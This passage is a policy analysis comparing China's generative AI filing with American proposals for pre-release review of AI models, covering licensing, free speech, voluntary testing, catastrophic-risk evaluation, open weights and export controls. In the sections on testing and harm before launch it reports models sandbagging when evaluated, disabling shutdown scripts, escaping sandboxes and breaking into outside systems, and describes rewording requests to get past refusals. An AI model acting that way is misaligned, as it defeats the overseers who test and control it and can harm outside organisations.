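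Advocates of mandatory pre-release review understandably prefer the FDA to China as a precedent. The FDA is American, and it examines whether a product will hurt people, which is much closer to what they want than China's test of how a model answers political questions.

Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the September negotiations, called for developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models". John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said that Congress could guard against the more consequential threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead. Neither cited China's review as a precedent in the statements Reuters quoted, although Sheehan's argument would support Thune's assurance.

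When American advocates do bring up China, they often present it as a rival or a negotiating partner. In a July report carried by KEDM (2026), Lee Tiedrich warned on public radio that if the United States did not develop the standards for evaluating AI, another country would, and the reporter added that China was trying to do so. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate an agreement with Xi Jinping on the development, testing and use of the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. In Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), Tegmark hopes that China and the United States will each impose safety standards on their own companies simply to protect themselves, then press the rest of the world to join them.

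## The case that China shows what licensing becomes

Opponents of pre-release review see the same Chinese history as a warning. Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, published *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* in May 2026, within days of the first reports that the White House might vet new AI models. Loesel (2026) argues that a review meant as a narrow precaution would turn into political control of AI, and that China shows how quickly this can happen.

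### From a registry to a veto

In Loesel's account, China began in 2022 with little more than a registry of algorithms. After the 2023 rules on generative AI, officials began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which in effect turned registration into licensing. The Chinese government now has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may generate.

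The rest of his argument would apply to any government with such a veto. If a company can't sell a model until officials approve it, those officials control its revenue and can ask for something in return. The early requests may be reasonable, such as proof that the model won't help users build a cyberweapon. But officials might later tell the company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X", and it would have the same commercial reason to comply. Every new administration would inherit this power, whatever its aims.

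Loesel simplifies the Chinese history. Registration stayed easy, and regulators gained the power to hold back chatbots through the separate generative AI filing. This hardly weakens his case, because the published rules never described that filing procedure, which arguably makes it a worse precedent than a registry tightened by lawmakers would have been.

More importantly, the Chinese review never had a narrow safety purpose to drift away from. It gave officials more power to pursue a political aim they already had. Loesel therefore needs other evidence for his fear that a test for cyberweapons in Washington would become a test of opinions.

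Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) that once a release needs the government's permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". His example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026. He thinks the dispute would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all commercial releases of Anthropic's best models. He expects AI companies under such a regime to compete less on technical merit and more on their standing with regulators.

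Castro also worries about delay. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvão, 2026) quotes his post on X saying that pre-release oversight could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon ...". He notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI companies often measure development in months. The comparison is weak because Trump's June order provides for 30 days of testing. Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones while under review, so China's record doesn't support his worry about delay either, though it is better evidence about political control.

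Some politicians who oppose heavy regulation present China as a competitor rather than as an example of what licensing becomes. This may be because it is awkward to argue both that regulation would let China win and that China regulates more heavily. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, uses Europe as his warning. In remarks the committee published as *We Must Do Both*, he says that the American and European economies were virtually the same size in 1993, and blames the gap that has opened since on Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach" to the internet. He describes China as a rival that would use AI for surveillance. Sam Liccardo (2026), a House Democrat, wrote in the Washington Post that excessive regulation would hand China "the keys to the 21st century".

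*The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI*, a TechRadar column, calls government vetting of commercial software highly unusual outside China and asks whether American officials would look for answers that depart from the party line.

### Approval before publication

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also favours free markets, objects that a release licence would break with the way the United States has long governed computing. American law has mostly dealt with harm after it happens. In 2024 he told a congressional hearing that President Biden's executive order on AI was no substitute for a national framework like the one Congress made for the internet in the 1990s. In a 2026 POLITICO article, republished by the advocacy group Encode, he suggested that government oversight of model releases could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

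"Prior restraint" is the legal term for requiring the government's authorisation before someone may express something, unlike defamation law, which punishes a speaker afterwards. American hostility to prior restraint goes back to censors who tried to control printing presses, and American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. Castro thinks AI models are closer to publishing than to medicines. He points out that even the narrow requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review has led to years of disputes over delays and restrictions on legitimate speech.

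The objection depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, says it does because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. The civil-liberties group FIRE warns that without this protection officials could dictate a chatbot's answers. It cites a company whose chatbot had given Trump an unflattering ranking. Nobody sued, but FIRE has no doubt that the threat of a lawsuit pushed the company to revise its outputs.

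American courts have not settled the question, and a model that can break into a computer network does more than express ideas. Thierer concedes that officials could probably test some kinds of safety without affecting speech, though he thinks the tests might eventually extend to it. The free-speech objection is therefore very strong against a Chinese-style test, which grades answers to political questions, and much weaker against a test of hacking ability. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests a similar boundary in its comments on a bill for voluntary standards. It wants the standards to be neutral about content and to suppress nothing beyond a short list of catastrophic harms.

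### Testing without a veto

Loesel and Castro both want the government to test models, so long as it can't block them. They would rely on CAISI, which has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes how this could help. A developer whose model had materially new capabilities would give it to CAISI two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that the model threatened, say, hospitals or election systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend them. CISA's director would then have to decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, the agency could draw on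 an existing federal fund to help exposed organisations find and fix their weaknesses. The company would still decide when to release the model, and the government would use the time before release to prepare the defenders.

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier chose a voluntary scheme partly because they doubted that the president could impose a compulsory one. The best legal basis they found was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government inspect companies' books and records to find weak points in defence supply chains, but they thought that forcing a company to hand over an AI model did not fit that power. Companies still had reasons to volunteer, since none would want to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a federal test, and cooperation might prevent a mandatory regime.

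Others like this approach because they doubt that a veto would make anyone safer. In the POLITICO article, Neil Chilson, a former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, says that approval would create a false sense of security, since laboratory tests can cover only some of the many settings in which people will use the technology. Helen Toner, who now leads CSET, adds that many of the worst risks come from what companies do with their models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and would lengthen the time when only the company had access.

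Critics on the other side say voluntary testing is too weak. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" and depends on agreements with the companies it tests. She would rather fund independent laboratories at universities and nonprofits.

In June, ten days after Trump signed his order for voluntary testing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down (Londoño, 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*). Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The law firm Steptoe says the flagship version went to about 20 organisations on a White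 House-approved list, which was not public and which nobody could apply to join.

By 26 June Ball was writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary programme had become a de facto licensing regime, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, so he isn't a neutral observer. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion, although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

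Juan Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, opposes an FDA for AI, but he thinks a formal regime would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic instead had to get the controls lifted through private talks.

Loesel had called CAISI an "off-ramp" that would let Washington avoid a Chinese-style system. The June events suggest that voluntary testing does little to protect a company when officials can use another law against it.

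### What depends on one-party rule

Any government that can block a release gains control over the developer's revenue. Anthropic negotiated for the release of its models even in a country with independent courts. Officials have the most power when they can stall, as they can in China. The deadline in the American AI Security Act would remove much of the advantage officials get from stalling.

Political demands depend more on the legal system. Chinese officials can make them openly because the rules call for them. An American agency that wrote political opinions into its conditions for release would probably lose in court. But it might never write them down, and courts and speech protections help most when officials have to give written reasons. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine the Trump administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content, and points to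 an executive order against "woke AI". A company that expects to need approval for its next model has little reason to sue or to tell the public about such a demand.

American officials should also find it harder to turn a light duty into a veto without new legislation. Ball and Frazier thought courts would probably reject a stretched reading of the law. They did not discuss export controls, which the administration used five weeks later. A court may still find such controls unlawful, but a company can lose weeks of sales before it gets a ruling. Some advocates of binding review would welcome a gradual move from voluntary to compulsory testing. One argues in Just Security that the June order has already built the "scaffolding" for a mandatory regime, above all a government benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities.

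China's experience doesn't show what happens when a different party inherits the power to review AI, because the Communist Party has run the review throughout. Loesel's argument on this point relies on American elections, and his essay opens with a counterexample. Within hours of returning to office, Trump rescinded Biden's requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. He could do so because Biden had imposed it by executive order. A licensing statute would be much harder to repeal, particularly under a divided government like the one Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes after the November midterms.

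### Carvão's conditions

Paulo Carvão accepts the parallel with China but not the conclusion that Washington should avoid compulsory review. In a May 2026 Forbes article, he writes that both governments want to see powerful models earlier because enforcement after release may come too late. He acknowledges that China's system is deeply tied to information control, and warns that an American safety review could also drift into licensing. But he thinks the case for testing is sound. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and says its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed. Carvão expects purely voluntary oversight to become harder to defend as AI spreads into health care, finance and defence.

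He wants Congress to define a narrow class of models and name the risks that officials may test for. In his view, the law should also set deadlines, allow appeals, protect trade secrets and require some public reporting. He quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks".

These safeguards, most of which China's generative AI filing lacks, would remove much of the leverage that worries Loesel. But they would not have stopped the Commerce Department in June, because it acted under export-control powers rather than a testing law. The Center for American Progress would cover that case too by requiring disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model, whichever law it uses.

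## Testing for prohibited content and testing for catastrophic risk

A chatbot passes the Chinese review by giving acceptable answers, but one that passes might still be able to help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. China's experience therefore can't show whether compulsory testing finds dangerous models, which is why some people regard it as weak evidence for either side of the debate over mandatory review.

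Few writers make this argument at length, but specialists in the Chinese rules support its main premise. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security failures rather than catastrophes. (This is James Zhang of Tsinghua University, not the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang.) Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that China classifies AI risks primarily by a system's capacity to shape political discourse. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes Chinese AI regulation before May 2026 as mainly filing, content moderation and data compliance.

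### Ordinary questions and determined users

The question-bank tests in the Chinese filing measure how a model typically responds to plain requests, whereas a catastrophic-risk evaluation measures the most a model can do for a skilled person who keeps trying.

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test models before release. Testers ask the model questions that require dangerous knowledge, for example about viruses. They also give it long tasks that involve using software tools, such as breaking into a simulated network. In "uplift" studies, they examine how much further people get with the model than with the other tools available to them.

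Only the first method looks like the test in the Chinese filing, where a refusal can be the right answer. But when testers are checking for dangerous knowledge, a refusal leaves them unsure whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and won't reveal it.

The published Chinese test doesn't require red teaming, the practice of trying to trick a model into doing what it should refuse to do. Bit Wise gives an invented example in which a chatbot declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then repeats the forbidden account once the user claims to be researching foreign misinformation. Such a chatbot could still pass the question-bank tests.

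Bit Wise adds that such simple tricks don't work on the Chinese chatbots on the market, and that a service usually closes the chat after a refusal. A separate Chinese standard on machine learning, from March 2024, covers adversarial attacks and may partly apply. The officials who test a chatbot may also test it harder than the company did.

A test that makes little effort to get past a model's refusals is a bigger problem when the possible harm is catastrophic, because the people most likely to cause that harm will try harder. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes to the form of a harmful request, but not its meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. A test that uses only one wording per question can miss this.

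The UK government's AI Security Institute sometimes tests advanced models by letting them act instead of only asking them questions. In August 2026, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed one of the institute's sandboxes, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A sandbox is a closed environment in which a model can run programs without reaching outside systems. A bank of questions about politics and discrimination could not have revealed this ability.

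Testing for catastrophic risk also requires a different kind of access. Chinese officials get test accounts for the finished product, which suit checking what the public will see. But a product's filters and refusals can hide what the underlying model can do. Testers measuring its full ability would prefer a version without those restrictions, along with secure computers and enough time to find the best way of using the model.

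Even then, the model's behaviour during the test may be misleading. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that recognised they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. A chatbot that gives acceptable answers only during a content test would be a nuisance for the CAC too, but the provider can read its later answers and correct it. If a model hides an ability to attack computer networks, however, an attack may be the first clear evidence of that ability.

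### What a 90 per cent pass mark can show

Under the Chinese standard, at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 listed risks. Suppose that a company draws 1,000 questions at random and that its chatbot gives an unacceptable answer 8 per cent of the time. The chatbot will fail about 80 questions on average. It can fail up to 100 and still pass, so it will pass about 99 per cent of such tests.

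A chatbot with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would pass about half the time, and one with a rate of 12 per cent only about 3 per cent of the time. The test can therefore distinguish fairly well between a chatbot slightly better than the pass mark and one slightly worse, provided that the company does not keep repeating it. With ten fresh samples, the 12 per cent chatbot would have roughly a one-in-four chance of passing at least once.

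A failure rate of several per cent can be tolerable in tests for prohibited content, because one bad answer usually reaches one user, filters may block it, and the provider can retrain the model afterwards.

For help with a biological weapon, an 8 per cent failure rate would be far too high, and even a perfect score on 1,000 questions would not be very reassuring. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* is greater than about 0.3 per cent. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect test is therefore about 0.3 per cent, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

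Levy and Perl point out that aviation has much stricter limits. The probability that a critical function such as flight control fails must be no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. To establish this, engineers have to document the software's whole development and show that it does its job under all foreseeable conditions, rather than rely on test questions. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model.

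The calculation also makes the test look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that future requests will resemble the test questions. Attackers choose their requests deliberately, rewording them until one works, and can then reuse or share the successful wording. If a model refused 95 per cent of dangerous requests, about the rate that TC260's May 2024 draft required for forbidden questions, and each rewording counted as an independent trial, someone who tried 45 wordings would have a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

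Levy and Perl say that no major regulatory framework, including China's, specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms. The Chinese standard has a numerical pass mark, but a score on a question bank doesn't limit how often a chatbot may fail in use. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set such a limit for a defined range of inputs, and a statistical test to check whether a system stays below it. Their method covers a system's own errors under random variation but explicitly excludes malicious attacks, so it would do little to settle the case of the person with 45 wordings.

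Evaluators of catastrophic risk can rely less on rates by asking whether a model can do something at all. One success under realistic conditions is strong evidence that it can, while a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used the model badly. In a content test, officials learn little from a single bad answer and most of what they want to know from the overall rate of bad answers.

This leaves evaluators with many uncertain results. Zhang and colleagues describe one from May 2025, when Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached a dangerous threshold and applied the stronger protections as a precaution. A law requiring such tests would have to specify what happens when a result is uncertain, and the Chinese pass mark offers no guidance on this.

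### Judging a result and fixing a failure

A trained reader can usually tell whether a chatbot's answer breaks Chinese content rules. The rules change often and some cases are doubtful, but companies can train their own staff to label answers, and classifiers can do much of the sorting. Judging whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work takes expertise in biology, and even a biologist might not know without laboratory work that nobody wants to do. Cyberattacks are easier to judge because testers can build a network and see whether the model breaks into it, though building a realistic one also takes specialist knowledge.

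The remedies differ as well. The usual Chinese remedy is more fine-tuning and another test. This can also help with catastrophic risks, and Western developers use refusals and filters too, but teaching a model to refuse does not necessarily remove its dangerous knowledge. Someone who steals the model may be able to undo the training, so a developer also has to protect the model from theft.

Many leading Western developers have written documents setting out what they will do at each level of danger, which Zhang and colleagues call frontier safety policies. For moderate risks, a company might add filters or restrict access, and for greater ones it might strengthen its security or postpone the release. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. Such promises are fragile, and in February 2026 Anthropic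 dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

Chinese officials can already delay a model's release, but they have used this power to change how chatbots answer questions. There is no public evidence that they have ever held back a model because it was too good at hacking, or until its developer had secured it against theft.

These differences weaken the argument for compulsory review more than the argument against it. Loesel's warning about political demands depends less on what officials measure, but the differences weaken it too. Chinese examiners grade political answers as part of their job, while American examiners who graded simulated break-ins would have to go outside their test to make a political demand.

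### Catastrophic risks in Chinese documents

Chinese officials have been aware of catastrophic risks for some time, and TC260 once mentioned them in the test requirements. In the February 2024 version, it told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including a model's ability to deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, and create biological or chemical weapons. According to Bit Wise, the main text gave no further details, so developers had nothing specific to test. The May 2024 draft national standard omitted the passage.

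The final standard apparently did not restore the 2024 passage, since Zhang and colleagues include nothing like it in their summary of the standard's 31 risks. They want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risk to the filing, and they cite the passage as a precedent.

TC260 continued to address the subject in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, four months after the draft. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the framework refers extensively to frontier risks and raises the question of how the committee would work them into its final standards. The framework does not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, added preventing loss of control as a principle. The Carnegie Endowment (2025)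 regards that version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

Version 3.0, prepared under the CAC's guidance, came out on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is more concrete than before. TC260 now cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, and of others that broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. It warns that an AI agent pursuing a legitimate goal might decide on and carry out a cyberattack by itself. It also notes that AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads.

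China's new framework still includes political concerns. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in South Korea's OhmyNews, contrasts the framework with the debate in the US Congress, which concentrates on how powerful a model is. The framework covers the catastrophic risks in the American debate, as well as threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. It also treats other countries' export controls as an AI safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

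### Could the filing carry other tests?

Zhang and colleagues describe how regulators could extend the filing to catastrophic risks. To complete the filing, a developer would also have to write a frontier safety policy that sets dangerous capability thresholds above its current model's level and lists planned safeguards for each. It would then test for catastrophic risk alongside the existing content tests. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does under its 2025 AI law, or prescribe them.

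Suitable tests exist in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, has published a suite of frontier risk evaluations and, with the safety organisation Concordia AI, a framework that sets thresholds for concern about the results. If a model nears a "yellow line", its developer should add protections and oversight. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, could lead to limits on further development or release.

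Government-affiliated researchers have done similar work. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, reported on tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. It rated two as high risk. It was concerned partly with how often people without professional skills could obtain complete attack code, which is much closer to an uplift study than to anything in the filing. The report also discussed frontier risks such as "alignment resistance", according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter.

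Developers' own safety practices are harder to assess. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test models before release, including by red teaming. But a Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they promised, though five other signatories hadn't either.

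At least some of the knowledge exists, but the filing has no rule requiring anyone to use it. The main Chinese documents have the following legal status.

| Document | What it covers | Legal force | Condition of launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI security standard (2025) | 31 risks, with most emphasis on political content | Recommended | Yes in practice, through the filing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Loss of control, autonomous cyberattacks and many other risks | Recommendations | No |
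| Emergency-response guidelines for generative AI (September 2025) | Handling of security incidents, with a brief mention of frontier risks | Guidance | No |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Agents' behaviour, including "operational loss of control" | Government policy | No separate launch test known |
| National standard for AI agents | Security of agents offered to the public | Mandatory once in force, but still a draft project | Possibly |
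| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | 31 risks, with attempts to break safeguards | None known | No sign of it |

Framework 3.0 addresses catastrophic risk most directly, but it is among the weakest in legal force. A Foreign Ministry spokesman described it as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). On catastrophic risks themselves, TC260 asks only for active study of principles that everyone could agree on.

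Officials also admit that their existing tests have gaps. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article from China's national radio (央广网), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says that China urgently needs regular professional testing that covers models' safeguards, contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. Another expert describes a system that would combine companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. This would help with the problem of companies marking their own tests, but it wouldn't by itself change what they test for.

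China's parliament has not filled the gap either. It added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it.

The industry ministry's benchmark looks more demanding than the question banks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting partners to build it in July 2026. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human oversight, and to test how well models resist "jailbreaks", prompts that get round their safeguards. This would make up for the missing red teaming. But the six qualities it plans to measure are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, which do not include skill at making weapons. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same number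 as the content standard. The CAC would also have to adopt the benchmark before it could affect a filing, because the ministry does not run the procedure.

The agent standard is the most serious candidate. The government approved its drafting in July 2026, under the CAC. According to 新华网's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), the finished standard would give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical testing. The article says the risk has spread from what AI systems write to what they do, and lists leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) also predicts that the standard will extend Chinese rules beyond content moderation and training data.

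Testing whether an agent exceeds its permissions is a limited version of testing whether it can escape control. Officials would have to watch what a system does in a realistic environment, and they would learn skills they could use in harder tests. If the final text requires such a test for market access, China will become a much better precedent for what American senators are discussing.

But the drafters may well keep focusing on everyday failures. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an earlier report proposing standards for agents dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, though it included some measures for keeping agents under human control. None of the risks named for the mandatory standard involves biological or chemical weapons.

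The standard would also apply only to agents offered to the public. TC260's most alarming examples in Framework 3.0 are of models that broke into outside systems during testing to improve their scores. A developer could run such a test months before it sought permission to launch.

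## Releases that China's approval does not cover

The generative AI filing has the same limit as the planned agent standard, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it and use it internally without seeking the CAC's approval.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, describes China's approach as regulating the service and not the model. This distinction matters mainly when a company publishes its model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run the model, instead of offering the model only through its own Chinese app.

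### One model and its routes to users

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful example because the company released it in stages. It launched the model in mid-July 2026, and ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded that week, gave 27 July as the expected release date for the weights. The table applies the filing rules to the ways K3, or a similar model, could reach users.

| Route | Does it trigger a filing? |
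|---|---|
| Moonshot's own staff test the model or write code with it | No |
| Moonshot offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China | Yes, the generative AI filing |
| Moonshot sells access to Chinese developers through an API | Generally yes, but uncertain if all the customers are businesses |
| A Chinese company builds a public app on Moonshot's API | Application registration, if Moonshot has filed the model |
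| Moonshot publishes the weights | No |
| A Chinese company runs the downloaded weights as a public service | Yes, that company needs its own generative AI filing |
| A Chinese bank runs the downloaded weights for its staff | Generally no |
| Moonshot or a foreign company serves only users abroad | No |
| Someone abroad retrains the weights to remove the refusals | No |

The filing requirement is least clear for business products. If a bank buys a model and lets its customers chat with it, the model is available to the public, and presumably somebody has to file. Filing is probably not required if only the bank's analysts use the model.

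No filing rule requires anyone to examine open weights before a developer releases them for download worldwide, yet officials may examine the same weights again each time another company uses them to build a service for the public in China.

Officials probably have more influence over such releases than the table suggests. The CAC is in contact with AI companies weekly and sometimes daily, according to The Cognitive Revolution, so it could ask a developer to wait. Many developers also want Chinese users, and officials may already have tested a chatbot based on the same model. But they will have tested the chatbot mainly for content, and with filters that don't come with the model's weights.

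Chinese officials have reasons for tolerating these releases. The largest models have trillions of parameters, and hardly anyone can run one on a laptop, so most people will use them through a business that the CAC can regulate. If a model caused trouble inside China, the government could have it removed from download sites and press cloud companies to drop it. The podcast's host thinks the government could even find an unregistered operator by the operator's electricity use. He finds the officials' confidence plausible within China but calls it a blind spot elsewhere, because no other government has that kind of control and nobody can recall weights from abroad.

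The argument about laptops is good for harms to ordinary users, such as a chatbot that encourages someone in a mental health crisis. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, since a criminal group can rent servers. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg in November 2026, cite the security company CrowdStrike, which said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. (They don't say whether the hackers ran their own copies.)

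Weights also spread when other developers build on them. According to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, build on Chinese ones. Kendra Schaefer, who leads the consultancy's technology policy research, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open weights.

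### Harm before launch

Hugging Face was also the victim of an incident that no launch review could have stopped. CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models* recounts how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened, so Chinese models can also help defenders.

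OpenAI was still testing the models, so a Chinese company in its position would not yet have needed a filing. An American law that let officials block a release would also have applied too late, unless it covered what developers do with a model before release. A law limited to releases might have made OpenAI more careful, and officials could have held the models back after the break-in, but by then the models had already attacked another company.

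To prevent this kind of harm, a government would have to regulate the testing itself, for example by setting standards for isolating the test environment or requiring notice before a developer gives a very capable model access to tools. Kimi K3's escape from the British institute's sandbox suggests that the government's own testers would have to meet the same standards, because compulsory testing in a badly secured laboratory could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

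### What developers publish

Outsiders could worry less about the gaps in the filing if Chinese developers published good safety tests of their own. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, looked for such tests for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and published its review as *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* on 8 October 2026. The firm found published results for 31 of the models, and only nine had results available at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

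SemiAnalysis counted a release if it could match a specific safety result to the model by name. The result could concern harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements that a company had tested a model did not count. Results for sixteen models appeared only after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab. Only three documents covered whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

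These figures cover only published test results, so they don't show that developers released 848 models untested. A company may test in private, and the count would include its tests for the generative AI filing only if it published the results. The counting method also lowers the percentage. Arab48 reports that the sample included 116 research models and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. If a company published thorough tests of its main model and then released nine smaller versions, nine of the ten releases would count as having no results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

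It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A foreign government that wants to know whether newly published Chinese weights are dangerous will usually have to test them itself, by which time anyone can download them.

### The export proposal of October 2026

The Chinese government has begun to use export law on some of these releases. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled technology exports. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. Comments closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still treated the additions as a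 proposal whose scope was unsettled.

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model met any one of three tests (detailed in ChinaTalk, 2026). The easiest to meet in practice is size, set at 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had reached that size by 20 October, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. A model would also qualify if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that threshold.

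Such large models can stay below the computing threshold because they use only a small part of their network for each piece of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. Going by its name, the Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure), the total would be 6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 would take about 175 trillion tokens. The size test still covers the model, but a developer could avoid that test by building a slightly smaller one.

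The remaining test is whether a model ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations. The ranking can be for overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures, so a mediocre but very popular model might qualify. The draft names no ranking body. A developer that publishes a model's weights on launch day may not yet know how the model will rank. Starting with an online service, as Moonshot did with K3, gives the developer some time to find out.

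None of these tests measures danger directly, so a small model trained specifically for hacking could fall below all three. Other items in the draft come closer to measuring danger, and they address catastrophic risk more directly than anything in the generative AI filing. The ministries would ban the export of AI technology that generates and disguises malicious code, if it met certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also require a licence for some AI tools that find software vulnerabilities.

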